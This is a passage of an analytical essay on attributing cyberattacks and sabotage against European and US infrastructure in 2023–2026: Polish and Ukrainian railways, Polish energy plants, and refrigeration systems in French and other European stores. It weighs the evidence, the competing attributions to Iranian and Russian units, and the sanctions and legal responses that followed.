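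So the case for blaming Tehran rests partly on a judgment by the Israeli government, which was at war with Iran. The judgment may still be right, but a sceptical third country would want to check it. The security company Hunt.io, which studied one of the attackers' servers in *Ababil of Minab Exposed*, said it had not independently verified Gambit's attribution.

Iran has used fictitious hacker groups before, and its hackers can pick a new name if investigators expose one. Microsoft assessed that a single Iranian state actor had run or been involved in eight such groups since 2022, though it was more confident about some than others. The Record's *Iranian intelligence service behind hack of LA transit system, researchers say* reports that the US Justice Department and outside experts also tie Handala, which claimed a destructive attack on the medical device maker Stryker in March 2026, to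 the same ministry.

Partners are harder to classify because the state doesn't fully control them. In August 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned hackers who, it said, often broke into networks for Iran's intelligence ministry. Five of them had been indicted a week earlier. Their American victims since late 2023 included energy companies and defence contractors. But the Treasury also described members as "heavily motivated by personal enrichment and greed", according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026). Some put their own profits ahead of the ministry's work, and some attacked Iranian companies, including two who took data from an Iranian telecommunications firm in 2025.

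These hackers stole data and did not sabotage equipment. If one of them had damaged a power company, the US government would have known the hacker's identity and usual employer, but not whether the ministry wanted the attack. This is close to Lin's story of Sergey and Ivan, except that here the go-between sometimes robs the sponsor's own country.

The right response depends on whether the group is independent, a front for a state, or a state's partner. An independent group has no ports or banks to sanction, so the victim's government has to find its members and get the country where they live to act against them. If the group is a front, treating the attack as a crime by unknown activists lets the sponsoring state escape responsibility. If it is a partner, the victim's government can charge the individuals and also hold the state responsible for employing or tolerating them, but it has less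 reason to assume that the state's leaders ordered every attack.

Researchers took weeks to name a group in the Iranian case and about two months in the Los Angeles case. Public claims can even slow attribution if investigators first have to decide between rival groups, as with the claims over European refrigeration systems in autumn 2026.

### Poland, August 2023

Disrupting trains in Poland required neither a famous hacking group nor a long intrusion. On the night of Friday 25 August 2023, unauthorised emergency-stop signals halted or delayed about 20 trains near Szczecin, in the north-west. Traffic resumed a few hours later, according to The Malaysian Insight's *Duo nabbed after Poland railway hacking* (2023). On Sunday morning, someone stopped trains in the Podlaskie region, on the other side of the country. Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reported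 that 25 more trains were stopped in four regions on Tuesday.

These attacks interfered directly with train movement, unlike an outage of ticket sales. The effect was brief because an emergency stop doesn't destroy anything, and staff could restart traffic once they knew the signal was false.

Russia was an obvious suspect because Poland was a main route for Western military aid to Ukraine. Railway staff had also reportedly heard the Russian national anthem during the disruption, but this is very weak evidence of who was responsible. Russian agents could have played it to frighten people, a prankster as a joke, or someone else to put the blame on Russia. In TVN24's *Investigation into series of train stoppages*, Stanisław Żaryn, the deputy coordinator of Poland's special services, said officials had no grounds at that stage to say a foreign state had inspired the incidents, but the geopolitical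 situation obliged them to look closely at who might be behind them.

Within hours of Sunday's incident, police in the eastern city of Białystok arrested two Polish men, aged 24 and 29, and accused them of halting trains three times that morning, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). One was a serving police officer. He had worked at the regional headquarters in a department whose duties included covert surveillance of transport, and the force dismissed him that Wednesday, Polskie Radio reported. The charges, which included creating a danger of a traffic disaster, carried six months to eight years in prison. A court agreed to hold the men for three months. Its press office said the evidence indicated that they were responsible, according to a news agency report republished by TWIAR.

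The arrests made it less likely that Russian saboteurs had caused all the stops. But the court case concerned Sunday's stops in Podlaskie and left open who had caused Friday's near Szczecin. The two men were also in custody before Tuesday's stops, so at least one other person must have been involved. Żaryn pointed to an incident in the south-west two hours after the arrests and said it could mean "a wider and coordinated practice". Copycats could also explain it, because the first incidents were national news and anyone who already knew how to stop a train that way could join in.

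A leading cybersecurity website described the affair as most likely a prank. *Polish Pranksters or Russian Saboteurs*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, left the question open. The arrests don't settle it, because a foreign intelligence service can pay local people to carry out an attack.

*Wired* put the cost of the equipment for the Polish attack at about $30, according to ASIS International. Sandworm, by contrast, spent 19 months on its first blackout. An AI agent could hardly have made the Polish attack cheaper, and the attack required no expert skill that an agent could have supplied. Researchers had identified Sandworm and Indra by comparing their malware with earlier cases, but the attackers in Poland left no malware to compare. An attack on physical infrastructure could therefore already be cheap and hard to trace without AI.

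Police were still able to trace the attack, finding two suspects within hours and equipment in one man's home. Amateurs can make mistakes that a professional would avoid, and anyone who has to be near the target takes a risk that a hacker abroad does not.

Low cost also doesn't explain the timing. The railway expert Adrian Furgalski told the Polish news agency PAP that the emergency-stop system had not been modernised in 50 years. People could presumably have abused it long before August 2023, but a wave of attacks came only then. Most people who can cheaply stop a train don't want to, so for this kind of attack the number of people with a motive matters more than the number with the ability. Publicity may encourage those who have both.

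### Ukraine, March 2025

The war in Ukraine provided a motive for attacking the state railway, Ukrzaliznytsia. With the country's airspace closed to civilian flights, millions of people depend on the railway. On 23 March 2025, a cyberattack took down its online services, including ticket sales through its website and app. Trains kept running, but passengers queued at station counters while the company worked to restore its systems. Online sales returned after about four days.

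Ukrainian officials said the methods were typical of Russian intelligence services. Suspecting Russia is reasonable given the war and its earlier attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure, but officials did not release evidence as detailed as the public record on Sandworm. No group is known to have credibly claimed responsibility, and no charges are publicly known.

The physical effect was smaller than in Poland, although the attack probably required far more skill and repairs took days instead of hours. The railway could sell tickets by hand and had practised working under attack. This is a modest form of deterrence by denial, since the hackers broke in but failed to stop the trains, if that was their aim.

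### Rail incidents in 2026

Two events in 2026 stopped trains across entire countries, and there is no evidence that either was a cyberattack. On 23 June the German railway's internal communication system failed, and engineers fixed it in about 90 minutes. SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026) reported no sign of hacking or physical damage, so a government would have had no evidence for blaming a hostile state that evening.

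The other stoppage was deliberate. CNA's *Dutch rail network crippled by suspected sabotage* (2026) reported that suspected sabotage at around 30 locations caused signalling failures across much of the Netherlands on 15 September, as the Dutch parliament opened for the year. The saboteurs physically interfered with the tracks. Media reports, based on chat messages, blamed farmers angry about plans to cut nitrogen pollution, but no group claimed responsibility. Police have arrested three people since November. None has appeared in court, because prosecutors said they lacked the evidence to justify detention, according to Darroch's *Third suspect arrested over nationwide railway sabotage campaign* (2026). Like the Polish stops, the Dutch sabotage shows that investigators can struggle to build a case even when the attackers use no computers.

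The year's cyberattacks affected passengers less. Two Japanese operators, Tokyo Metro and Keio, disclosed separate attacks in September that did not affect passenger travel, according to *Japanese Railway Operators Hit with Weekend Cyber Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026). In late November, a suspected attack on a German technology supplier disrupted ticket apps for nearly a week. *German public transportation apps disrupted for week after suspected cyberattack* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that people could not book trips or open tickets they had already bought. The supplier had not disclosed what kind of incident it was. In Los Angeles, buses and trains also kept running, but riders could not load fares onto the agency's app.

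Only the Los Angeles campaign has public evidence of AI use, and that evidence is thin. Gambit inferred from a video the hackers released that they had used ChatGPT to improve their scripts. Cybersecurity Dive discusses those scripts in connection with Agnik, a company whose car-tracking service the same group attacked in April, so it is unclear whether the hackers used AI in the attack on LA Metro itself. At most, that attack was AI-assisted, and the hackers did some of the deletion by hand.

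Gambit concluded more broadly that, as AI spreads, "any actor, skilled or not", will be able to run such a campaign. Better models may well make that true, but this campaign is poor evidence for it, because the hackers had a ministry's backing and asked a chatbot to improve their code. The campaign destroyed data but did not move or stop any trains. No public evidence connects AI to any attack that has interfered with train movement.

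The hackers may still have taken files useful for a later attack. On a server that the attackers had left open to the internet, Hunt.io found backups from LA Metro's supervisory control system, which lets operators oversee equipment remotely. Such files could help an intruder understand how a railway's equipment works. Sandworm spent 14 months acquiring similar knowledge inside Ukraine's electricity companies.

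## The attack on Polish energy plants in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers damaged equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and stopped a turbine at a small heat and power plant. They also tried to wipe the computers of a much larger heat and power plant and of a manufacturer. No customers lost heat or electricity. Polish officials blamed Russia within weeks, but investigators disagreed about which of two hacking groups, belonging to different Russian intelligence services, was responsible.

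### What the attackers damaged

The main account of the attack is the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, published a month later. The report compares the attacks to arson because the attackers only wanted to destroy things and never asked for money.

The wind and solar farms suffered most of the lasting damage. Each farm feeds the grid through a substation that usually has no staff, so the regional grid operator monitors and controls the substation remotely. The attackers broke into these substations and disabled the controllers that relay readings and commands, so the grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them. In two cases the attackers also disabled devices that protect the equipment from faults.

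The large heat and power plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders explored its network between March and July 2025, showing particular interest in its industrial systems. Intruders were active there again late in the year, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the same people. On 29 December, the attackers launched DynoWiper, a program that destroys data. The plant's security software stopped it after it had started running on more than 100 machines. The attackers changed the program and tried again the same day, but failed.

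The manufacturer had no connection to the energy companies, and CERT Polska considers it an opportunistic target.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, released in August 2026, disclosed that the steam turbine and water treatment system at the smaller plant stopped at about seven in the morning. The plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people and is the only place where the attackers are known to have interrupted a physical process. Maintenance was under way, so the company assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it already knew about the other attacks.

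Investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened at the second heat plant, because the attackers had erased or destroyed much of the evidence. The attackers had reached the plant from one of the compromised wind farms, over a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with both sites. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that investigators could reconstruct this route only because one router running older software had kept its log.

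Rid and Buchanan warned that a victim may be unable to tell a small power cut from an accident. Staff at this plant noticed the shutdown at once but wrongly blamed the contractor. If the attackers had hit only this plant, the staff might still believe that, and no government would have known there was an attack to respond to.

The intruders stopped the smaller plant's turbine after only 11 days in its network. SANS and E-ISAC estimate that Sandworm had six months or more to study the Ukrainian companies' networks from inside before the 2015 blackout. But Sandworm was preparing to black out dozens of substations at once, while the intruders in Poland caused one brief shutdown.

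### Why heat and electricity kept flowing

The farms kept generating because the attackers broke the farms' link to the grid operator but left the generating equipment alone. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too. Losing all the affected farms at once would still not have destabilised the national grid.

Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* suggests that, to affect supply, the attackers would have needed to know more about individual sites or to get into many more of them at once. Getting into many more may be easier than it sounds, because small renewable sites often have tight security budgets and fall below the size at which stricter rules apply. Many also share a standard setup, so an attacker can reuse the same work at one site after another.

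Security software limited the damage at the large plant. Staff at the smaller one began restoring the controllers from backups at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network.

Officials have described the danger very differently. In January, the Polish government (2026) said the country had defended itself successfully, with no blackout or other negative consequences, but a senior minister said the attack had come "very close" to causing a blackout. In July, the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. That number is close to CERT Polska's count of the large plant's heating customers, and CERT Polska's analysis of the farms gives no reason to expect a blackout on that scale. Britain may have unpublished intelligence, but the public evidence better fits the calmer description. To respond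 in proportion, a government has to decide whether it is responding to wrecked controllers or to a blackout that nearly happened.

### A wiper that AI probably helped to write

The only sign of AI use that investigators found was at the manufacturer. The attackers used a different wiper there, which CERT Polska calls LazyWiper. CERT Polska thinks a large language model probably wrote the part that overwrites files. That part differs in style from the rest of the program and contains nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. Elsewhere in its report, CERT Polska says a model probably generated most of the program. It does not name a model.

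The code was not very good. Its method of overwriting files was apparently meant to save time, but it was much slower than overwriting them completely.

If CERT Polska is right, the attack on the manufacturer was AI-assisted, but no public evidence shows that an AI agent operated any of the attacks. ESET analyzed DynoWiper separately and reported no AI-written code in it. The attackers automated some of the destruction at the energy sites, but a simple script can do that. At the wind and solar farms, when the attack failed on one device, it did not continue to the next ones in the same part of the network. An AI agent would probably have tried something else. The intruders who explored the large plant in the spring also worked mostly during business hours, as people do.

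LazyWiper had no distinctive features, so CERT Polska could not use it to identify the attackers. This is an early example of AI removing the clues that a programmer's style can give. The missing clues mattered little here, because the attackers distributed LazyWiper with a script almost identical to the one they used at the large plant. The similarity between the scripts connects the two attacks regardless of who or what wrote the wiper.

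### Berserk Bear or Sandworm

ESET (2026) attributed the attack to Sandworm in January, with medium confidence. Its main evidence was DynoWiper's resemblance to ZOV, an earlier wiper that ESET attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. ZOV had hit a Ukrainian financial institution in November 2025. The two wipers choose and destroy files in similar ways. The attackers also spread them through the victims' networks by similar methods, although the scripts that did this share little code.

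The target also fitted Sandworm, which often attacks energy companies and had spied on Polish ones before. ESET added that it knew of no other recently active group that had used wipers against targets in the EU. This is its weakest argument, because a group that had never done so could have started with this attack. ESET also gave a reason to doubt its own conclusion. Sandworm's earlier operations in Poland were covert spying or, in 2022, sabotage disguised as criminal extortion, but this attack was not disguised.

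Dragos reached the same conclusion with moderate confidence. It attributed the attack to a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm and which it holds responsible for the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. Dragos had first-hand evidence because it helped one of the victims respond to the attack. But its report, *ELECTRUM*, leaves out details of that work to protect the customer, which makes the attribution harder for outsiders to check.

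CERT Polska started with the machines that the attackers had used to reach their victims, including hijacked servers and routers. Using commercial records of internet traffic, it found more hijacked devices that looked almost identical. These devices communicated in largely the same way as a network that Cisco and the FBI had already described. That network was used by a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and others call Berserk Bear. The group was known for its interest in energy companies and its ability to attack industrial devices, but nobody had publicly tied it to a destructive attack before.

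CERT Polska also compared DynoWiper with Sandworm's older wipers. It saw some similarities but thought they were too general to show who wrote DynoWiper. It did not rule out that Sandworm took part in the attack.

Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because one group can imitate another's wiper and two groups can use the same hijacked routers. But CERT Polska's evidence covers more of the operation. The attackers used the matching infrastructure to break in, steal data, deploy the wiper and damage server disks, and they used some of the same machines against several victims. ESET relies mainly on the wiper and says it could not see how the attackers first got in. CERT Polska therefore has the better evidence about who ran the operation, while ESET's may be more useful for tracing where the wiper came from.

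Both attributions could be partly right. ESET suggests that another group may have prepared the attack and then worked with Sandworm on the destruction. ESET had confirmed a similar arrangement in Ukraine in 2025, where a group called UAC-0099 broke into networks and passed promising targets to Sandworm. In Poland, though, the infrastructure linked to Berserk Bear was still in use during the destructive stage, so a handover would have had to include those machines. Alternatively, Berserk Bear could have run the whole attack with a wiper that Sandworm supplied. No one has published direct evidence for either explanation.

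Sandworm belongs to the GRU, while Berserk Bear is one of several names for hackers at Centre 16, the signals intelligence arm of the Federal Security Service (FSB). If the GRU was responsible, the attack extended a ten-year campaign against power companies into a NATO country. If the FSB was responsible, a group previously known publicly only for spying has turned to sabotage, and a power company that finds Berserk Bear in its network can no longer assume that the intruders only want information.

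### The response in July 2026

By late January, before CERT Polska published its findings, Polish officials had blamed Russia, as Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper* reported. The government also promised stronger safeguards, including a new cybersecurity law.

The EU and Britain formally attributed the attack to Centre 16 on 13 July 2026. EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, a statement on behalf of the EU, held the Centre responsible for sabotaging Polish infrastructure, including heat and power plants. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) said the EU had made the attribution on behalf of all 27 member states, and that the Centre had also tried to sabotage water treatment in Poland. Neither the EU nor Britain explained what evidence it had used, so outsiders can't tell whether they relied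 on CERT Polska's work or on secret intelligence.

In August, CERT Polska described the attack on the smaller plant without attributing it to anyone. But it had traced the intruders back to one of the wind farms, and what they did to the network equipment matched the damage at the other farms.

The Kyiv Independent reported that NATO's governing council also took note of the two statements and called on Russia to stop. The United States was not part of the sanctions package, but it led a technical warning, released the same day by the NSA (2026) and partner agencies, about Centre 16's attacks on poorly secured routers. OT-ISAC, a group where operators of industrial systems share information about threats, noted that the warning covered break-ins to network devices, not the manipulation of control systems.

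Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out cyberattacks. In June, President Vladimir Putin called European allegations of sabotage baseless, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

The formal attribution took six and a half months, whereas the EU took more than four and a half years to impose sanctions after the first Ukrainian blackout. The EU had no sanctions rules for cyberattacks until May 2019 (Council of the EU, 2026), which explains part of the difference. Poland, unlike Ukraine, also belongs to the EU and NATO.

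The sanctions did not closely match the accusation. The EU sanctioned nine people and four entities, and Britain sanctioned 24 people and entities. The British list includes three senior GRU figures, a company accused of helping the GRU recruit hackers, and ten people connected with Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media company. Neither announcement describes anyone as an officer of Centre 16 or connects a sanctioned person to the attack on Poland.

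One of the hackers on both lists, Yuliya Pankratova, had worked for Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, the persona that posted videos of water utilities' control screens. In its legal text, which the Polish database INFORLEX (2026) reproduces, the EU links that group to the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies, the unit behind Sandworm. So the EU blamed the FSB for the Polish attack and, on the same day, punished someone it links to the other suspect. The two decisions are consistent because the sanctions covered many operations across Europe. But no individual has been publicly punished for the attack on Poland.

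### Naming a state and naming a unit

The dispute over the two groups did little to stop governments from blaming Russia. In Lin's terms, they could identify the sponsor without settling who carried out the attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* presents a model in which confusion between suspects can embolden all of them. That problem is smaller when both suspects answer to the same government, because a penalty on the Russian state reaches the sponsor whether the hackers worked for the GRU or the FSB.

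A response aimed at specific people or agencies requires knowing which ones were responsible. Prosecutors have to prove what particular people did, and freezing a GRU officer's assets does not punish the FSB. Defenders also need to know which group to look for. A company that searches its network only for Sandworm's usual tools could miss the hijacked routers that Berserk Bear uses.

It is hard to find clear harm from the disagreement in this case. No one has publicly said that it delayed the sanctions, and Putin dismissed the accusations as a whole without exploiting it. The disagreement may have mattered more to countries that were not already inclined to blame Russia, since they saw respected investigators give different answers. The July statements may not have persuaded those countries, because the statements named a unit without giving reasons.

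EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) says the measures significantly increase the consequences Russia faces for its behaviour. The visible consequences for Centre 16 so far are bad publicity and a warning that may help defenders remove it from their networks. The measures probably also add little pressure on the Kremlin, because Britain alone had already sanctioned more than 3,400 targets over the war in Ukraine.

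## The attacks on European refrigeration systems in autumn 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers tampered with the refrigeration equipment of about 700 French stores. Food spoiled and at least 15 fires started. Three weeks later, freezers heated up in at least 11 other European countries, and someone interfered with cold storage at the French blood service. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the October attack, and Iran denied it. Two Russian-aligned hacking groups have claimed responsibility. The method was simple enough that many people could have used it, which makes these statements harder to judge.

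### October: 700 French stores

The main official account is *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), by CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team. CERT-FR published it for the Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre, which brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the military's cyber command and procurement agency, and the foreign and domestic intelligence services.

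According to this account, the attackers changed settings on refrigeration controllers so that the equipment warmed food instead of cooling it. Most of the victims belonged to large chains such as Carrefour, Leclerc and Intermarché, but they also included several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some cooperative food factories. At the same time, the attackers targeted control equipment at small hydroelectric sites. CERT-FR describes the effects there as moderate and considers this part of the same attack.

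Estimates of the cost vary widely. Xinhua's *La France accuse l'Iran d'être responsable de la cyberattaque contre les frigos* (2026) repeats a French broadcaster's figure of several million euros. Vie publique's *Cyberattaques contre des supermarchés*, a summary on a French government website, puts the lost food alone at tens of millions. The lower figure is equivalent to several thousand euros per store, and the higher one to tens of thousands.

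The controllers were reachable from the internet and poorly protected, so the attackers could skip most of the preparation that Sandworm had needed in Ukraine. They also didn't have to study each of the 700 businesses, because a refrigeration controller does the same simple job in every shop.

The damage was also harder to undo than a blackout, because thawed meat cannot be salvaged. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, staff restored power within hours. The fires made the attack more dangerous than one would expect from a strike on refrigeration, although CERT-FR mentions no injuries. The French government called the attack the first cyber campaign on French territory carried out purely for sabotage.

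Similar attacks had happened in other countries, but the French attack was much larger. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that in October 2025 a refrigeration manufacturer reminded customers that hackers had attacked supermarkets in Russia at the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and 40 stores in Israel.

### November: eleven countries and a blood service

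The second wave began in the early hours of Monday 2 November. Martin counted more than 50 affected stores in Belgium, a "limited number" in Sweden, and over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. A supermarket manager in southern Sweden told the broadcaster TV4 that heat was blowing into the freezers and that staff could not change the temperature.

DomainTools Investigations, an American company that tracks internet infrastructure, adds Portugal, Romania, Germany, Finland and Italy to the list in *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026). British authorities confirmed attempted intrusions at meat-processing businesses. ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026) gives a total of more than 100 establishments, so the November wave reached many more countries than the October one but probably hit far fewer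 sites.

The most worrying targets were three sites of the French blood service, where someone manipulated the cold-storage equipment. Independent temperature monitoring prevented the loss of any stored medical products, and staff moved some of the blood to other units. Such monitoring is a form of deterrence by denial because it makes tampering with the equipment much less useful.

Few shops could be fixed that easily. The head of Sabcobel, a Belgian installation company, said that about 20 of the hundreds of refrigeration units it manages had been affected, and that these needed physical changes as well as new software. Responsibility is also divided among chains, independent shopkeepers, installers and manufacturers. The French attack had been in the news for three weeks by then, but many of them evidently had too little time to respond or were not alarmed enough to do so.

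On 4 November, the European Commission, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Europol's cybercrime centre and two networks of national authorities issued a joint statement calling for immediate protective measures, but they could not order manufacturers to repair anything. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to support a product for a period that reflects its expected lifetime, but only from December 2027. Martin found that one manufacturer had already cited recent European legislation as a reason to stop supporting older products, because continued support would bring new legal duties. The Act may therefore lead manufacturers to stop updating some equipment sooner.

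### Claims and doubts about who was responsible

Katrien Eggers, the spokesperson for Belgium's national cybersecurity centre, said on the day of the second wave, in November, that nobody knew who was behind it and that "it may never be possible to identify them". At that point no group had claimed either wave, and investigators did not know whether the same people had carried out both.

Two days later, the Russian-aligned groups NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest Alliance reportedly claimed responsibility for the supermarket attacks in a video. DomainTools Investigations does not report that they distinguished between the October and November attacks. It considers the claim consistent with the groups' history of attacking exposed control systems. However, it notes that the press had already reported every detail they disclosed and that no independent forensic evidence supports the claim.

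The timing also counts against the claim, at least for the first wave. Groups that attack to get attention would have had little reason to wait more than three weeks before taking credit for an attack on 700 stores. The delay is easier to explain if the claimants carried out only the November attacks, or neither wave. Unlike the Cyber Partisans in Belarus, the attackers had no decryption keys to offer as proof, but they could have shown something from inside the systems that journalists hadn't seen.

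Romania's national cybersecurity director disagreed with the groups' supporters and, in effect, with the French. The director described the attacks as technically unsophisticated and did not suspect a state. Romania was hit only in the second wave, so the director was probably judging by what happened in November. Even for the November attacks, a simple method is weak evidence that no state was involved. Governments have no reason to use a complex method when a simple one works, and a state's hackers may prefer a method anyone could have used because it makes the attack easier to deny.

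### France's case against Shahid Kaveh

France accused the Revolutionary Guards on 9 November, four weeks after discovering the first attack. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, made the accusation to reporters after a G7 meeting in Paris. The coordination centre published its reasons the same day, naming the Guards as the sponsor and Shahid Kaveh, an offensive unit in their Electronic and Cyber Centre, as the group that carried out the attack.

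The accusation covers only the October attacks. The French document does not address the second wave (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*) or the attack on the blood service (Poireault, 2026, *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*). As of that day, no government had publicly attributed the November wave.

CERT-FR blames only Shahid Kaveh for the refrigeration attacks, although ABC News reported that France blamed two units. CERT-FR links the other unit, Shahid Shoostari, to older operations, including the defacement of the satirical newspaper *Charlie Hebdo*'s online shop in 2023 and an attempt during the 2024 Paris Olympics to make public display screens show images condemning Israeli athletes' participation.

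For the October attack, CERT-FR lists four pieces of evidence:

- The attackers used the same infrastructure, in the same period, to scout control equipment of a kind found in small and medium-sized energy and water plants. They did so with techniques that Shahid Kaveh has used since at least April 2026. This is the strongest item, because it connects the refrigeration attack to a wider operation. But the last link, from that operation to the unit, is a similarity of method, and others could use the same techniques.
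- They searched for targets with a scanning tool that the unit usually uses. The tool is not exclusive to the unit, so this adds little by itself.
- CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet associated with the unit, publicised the attack from 13 October. By then news agencies had already photographed empty refrigerators in French shops, and the outlet could simply have picked up the story.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi in the attackers' infrastructure. An Iranian operator could easily leave such traces, but so could someone who wanted to frame Iran.

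Investigators at the Paris prosecutor's office also found internet addresses that led to devices in Iran, according to Xinhua. CERT-FR's list does not include them. The attackers may have borrowed those devices, as in Lin's story of Karen's computer. But most attackers who borrow a machine do it to appear to be somewhere else, and Iran would be a poor choice for anyone who only wanted to avoid suspicion. The addresses are therefore most likely either a careless mistake or a false flag.

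The unit's history may be more persuasive than some of the listed evidence. According to CERT-FR, Shahid Kaveh claimed responsibility for a large sabotage campaign against Israeli and American interests in March and April 2026, which hit Israeli refrigeration systems among other equipment. In April, the unit was also scouting industrial equipment in France. Few other groups are known to have had both the interest and the recent practice.

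Someone else could have faked this evidence, but that would have meant planting the language, arranging the Iranian addresses and copying the unit's reconnaissance just to spoil frozen food. An intelligence service could do this, but a prankster or small activist group probably would not bother. On the published evidence, Shahid Kaveh is the most likely culprit in October, though the case is much weaker than the one Mandiant made against the Chinese army unit in 2013.

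France probably has more evidence than it published. It was apparently able to observe the unit's reconnaissance in April, six months before the attack, and two of the agencies behind the accusation are intelligence services. The public cannot check any evidence that remains secret.

### The objection that nobody has verified it

Four days after the accusation, DomainTools Investigations argued that no one had independently verified either the Russian-aligned groups' claim or the French attribution. It called the attack method "trivial" and said any individual who discovered the systems could have carried out the attack. It therefore considers it hard to determine who was responsible or why.

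The objection is right that the French findings are hard to check. CERT-FR describes what its investigators found but gives outside specialists little to test. After the attack on Polish energy plants, ESET and CERT Polska published enough detail for readers to see why the two disagreed, but nobody can debate the French findings in that way.

Neither claim has been verified, but the French one is stronger. French investigators examined traces in the infrastructure that the attackers had used, while the Russian-aligned groups offered only facts that anyone could have read in a newspaper. France also has more to lose from a mistake, because it has accused a foreign government and started a criminal case that it may eventually have to prove in court.

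The more serious part of the objection is that the attacks were simple. Investigators could rule out almost everyone in the Stuxnet case from its sophistication alone, but they could rule out hardly anyone in the refrigeration attacks that way. They had to rely on other evidence, most of which is either easy to fake or secret. The attacks also required no malware, only changes that an authorised technician could have made, so researchers had no code to compare with earlier cases.

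Different attackers may also have carried out the two waves. News reports had made the idea widely known by November, much as they had with the Polish train stoppages, and copycats could have tried it elsewhere. In that case, France could be right about the October attacks and the Russian-aligned groups about some of the November ones. No one has published evidence for this, but the possibility is a reason not to use the French findings to explain what happened in Belgium or Sweden.

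### A unit the United States already wanted

Shahid Kaveh is better known as CyberAv3ngers, one of several hacktivist personas that publicly claim some of its attacks. The others include Soldiers of Solomon, Mr. Soul and Cyber Isnaad Front. In the terms used for the railway attacks, these personas are fronts, not independent groups.

In November 2023, CyberAv3ngers claimed a campaign against controllers made by an Israeli company and also used in the United States and Europe. The victims included American water utilities. The US State Department later offered up to $10 million for information on six Revolutionary Guards officials connected to those attacks. In 2026, American agencies identified Shahid Kaveh as another name for the group and linked the group to disruptions in several sectors of US infrastructure. In September, the State Department offered another reward, for information on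 Amir Yaryab, whom it accused of overseeing the group's operations.

Two of the three men named in the French document were already on the American list: Hamid Reza Lashgarian, the head of the Guards' cyber centre, and Mahdi Lashgarian, a commander of Shahid Kaveh. According to Martin, the third, the commander Reza Salarvand, had not been publicly identified before. If the French are right, the two Lashgarians were in charge when the unit attacked 700 stores in a G7 country, although rewards had already been offered for them. In that case, exposing them had not removed them from their posts or ended the unit's operations.

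It may have made the unit more discreet. By 2 November none of its personas had claimed the French attack, although they exist to take credit for attacks. Indra was similarly silent after the Iranian railway attack. The unit may have stayed silent to hurt France while letting Tehran deny involvement. It may also have been silent because it was innocent, though it would then have passed up a chance to take credit for someone else's attack.

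### The decision to accuse Iran

France could have kept its conclusions private. On 16 October, four days after the first wave, La Lettre's *Emmanuel Macron et le Quai bloquent un rapport sur les ingérences iraniennes* (2026) reported a separate case in which French agencies had documented Iranian online influence operations and wanted to publish their findings. The president's office preferred not to expose the evidence and insisted on a restrained reply to Tehran.

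Less than a month later, the same government publicly accused Iran of sabotage. Intelligence Online's *Comment Paris a attribué à Téhéran la cyberattaque sur ses supermarchés* (2026) describes secret exchanges at the top of the French state before the accusation, which it calls the country's most strategic attribution. The scale of the damage, the fires and then the attack on the blood service may have made restraint harder to defend. The accusation may have had to wait for a political decision, so four weeks is an upper limit on how long the investigators needed.

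Four weeks is still fast compared with the six and a half months the EU took to respond to the attack on Polish energy plants. France had the advantage of acting alone, against a unit the United States had already exposed.

Iran rejected the accusation the next day. Its foreign ministry called it "baseless and biased" and mocked a government "unable even to control refrigerator temperatures". According to Xinhua's *L'Iran rejette les accusations françaises d'implication dans une cyberattaque* (2026), the ministry also accused France of trying to distract the public from its destructive policies and said Iran would take appropriate measures against illegal foreign activities. No report of the statement mentions a response to the specific evidence. The denial is little evidence either way, because Iran routinely denies such operations and would also have denied this one if it were innocent.

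### Warrants, an ambassador and unfinished sanctions

The French response began on the day of the accusation. The government summoned Iran's ambassador, and the Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, opened a judicial investigation into the head of Shahid Kaveh, two deputies and anyone else investigators may identify. Beccuau also requested international arrest warrants. ABC News reported that the prosecutor's office had issued the warrants, but Martin and Poireault both describe them as requests. Iran is very unlikely to hand over its officers, so warrants would mainly restrict their travel.

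Barrot also promised European sanctions, including entry bans and asset freezes. On 16 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that the EU was preparing them and that the recent attacks showed Europe was within Tehran's reach. Kallas did not name any targets, according to InternetUA's *ЄС планує санкції проти Ірану після кібератак на холодильники в супермаркетах* (2026). The EU already sanctions the Revolutionary Guards and lists them as a terrorist organisation. New sanctions can therefore add little against the Guards as a whole, though they could reach individuals not yet listed.

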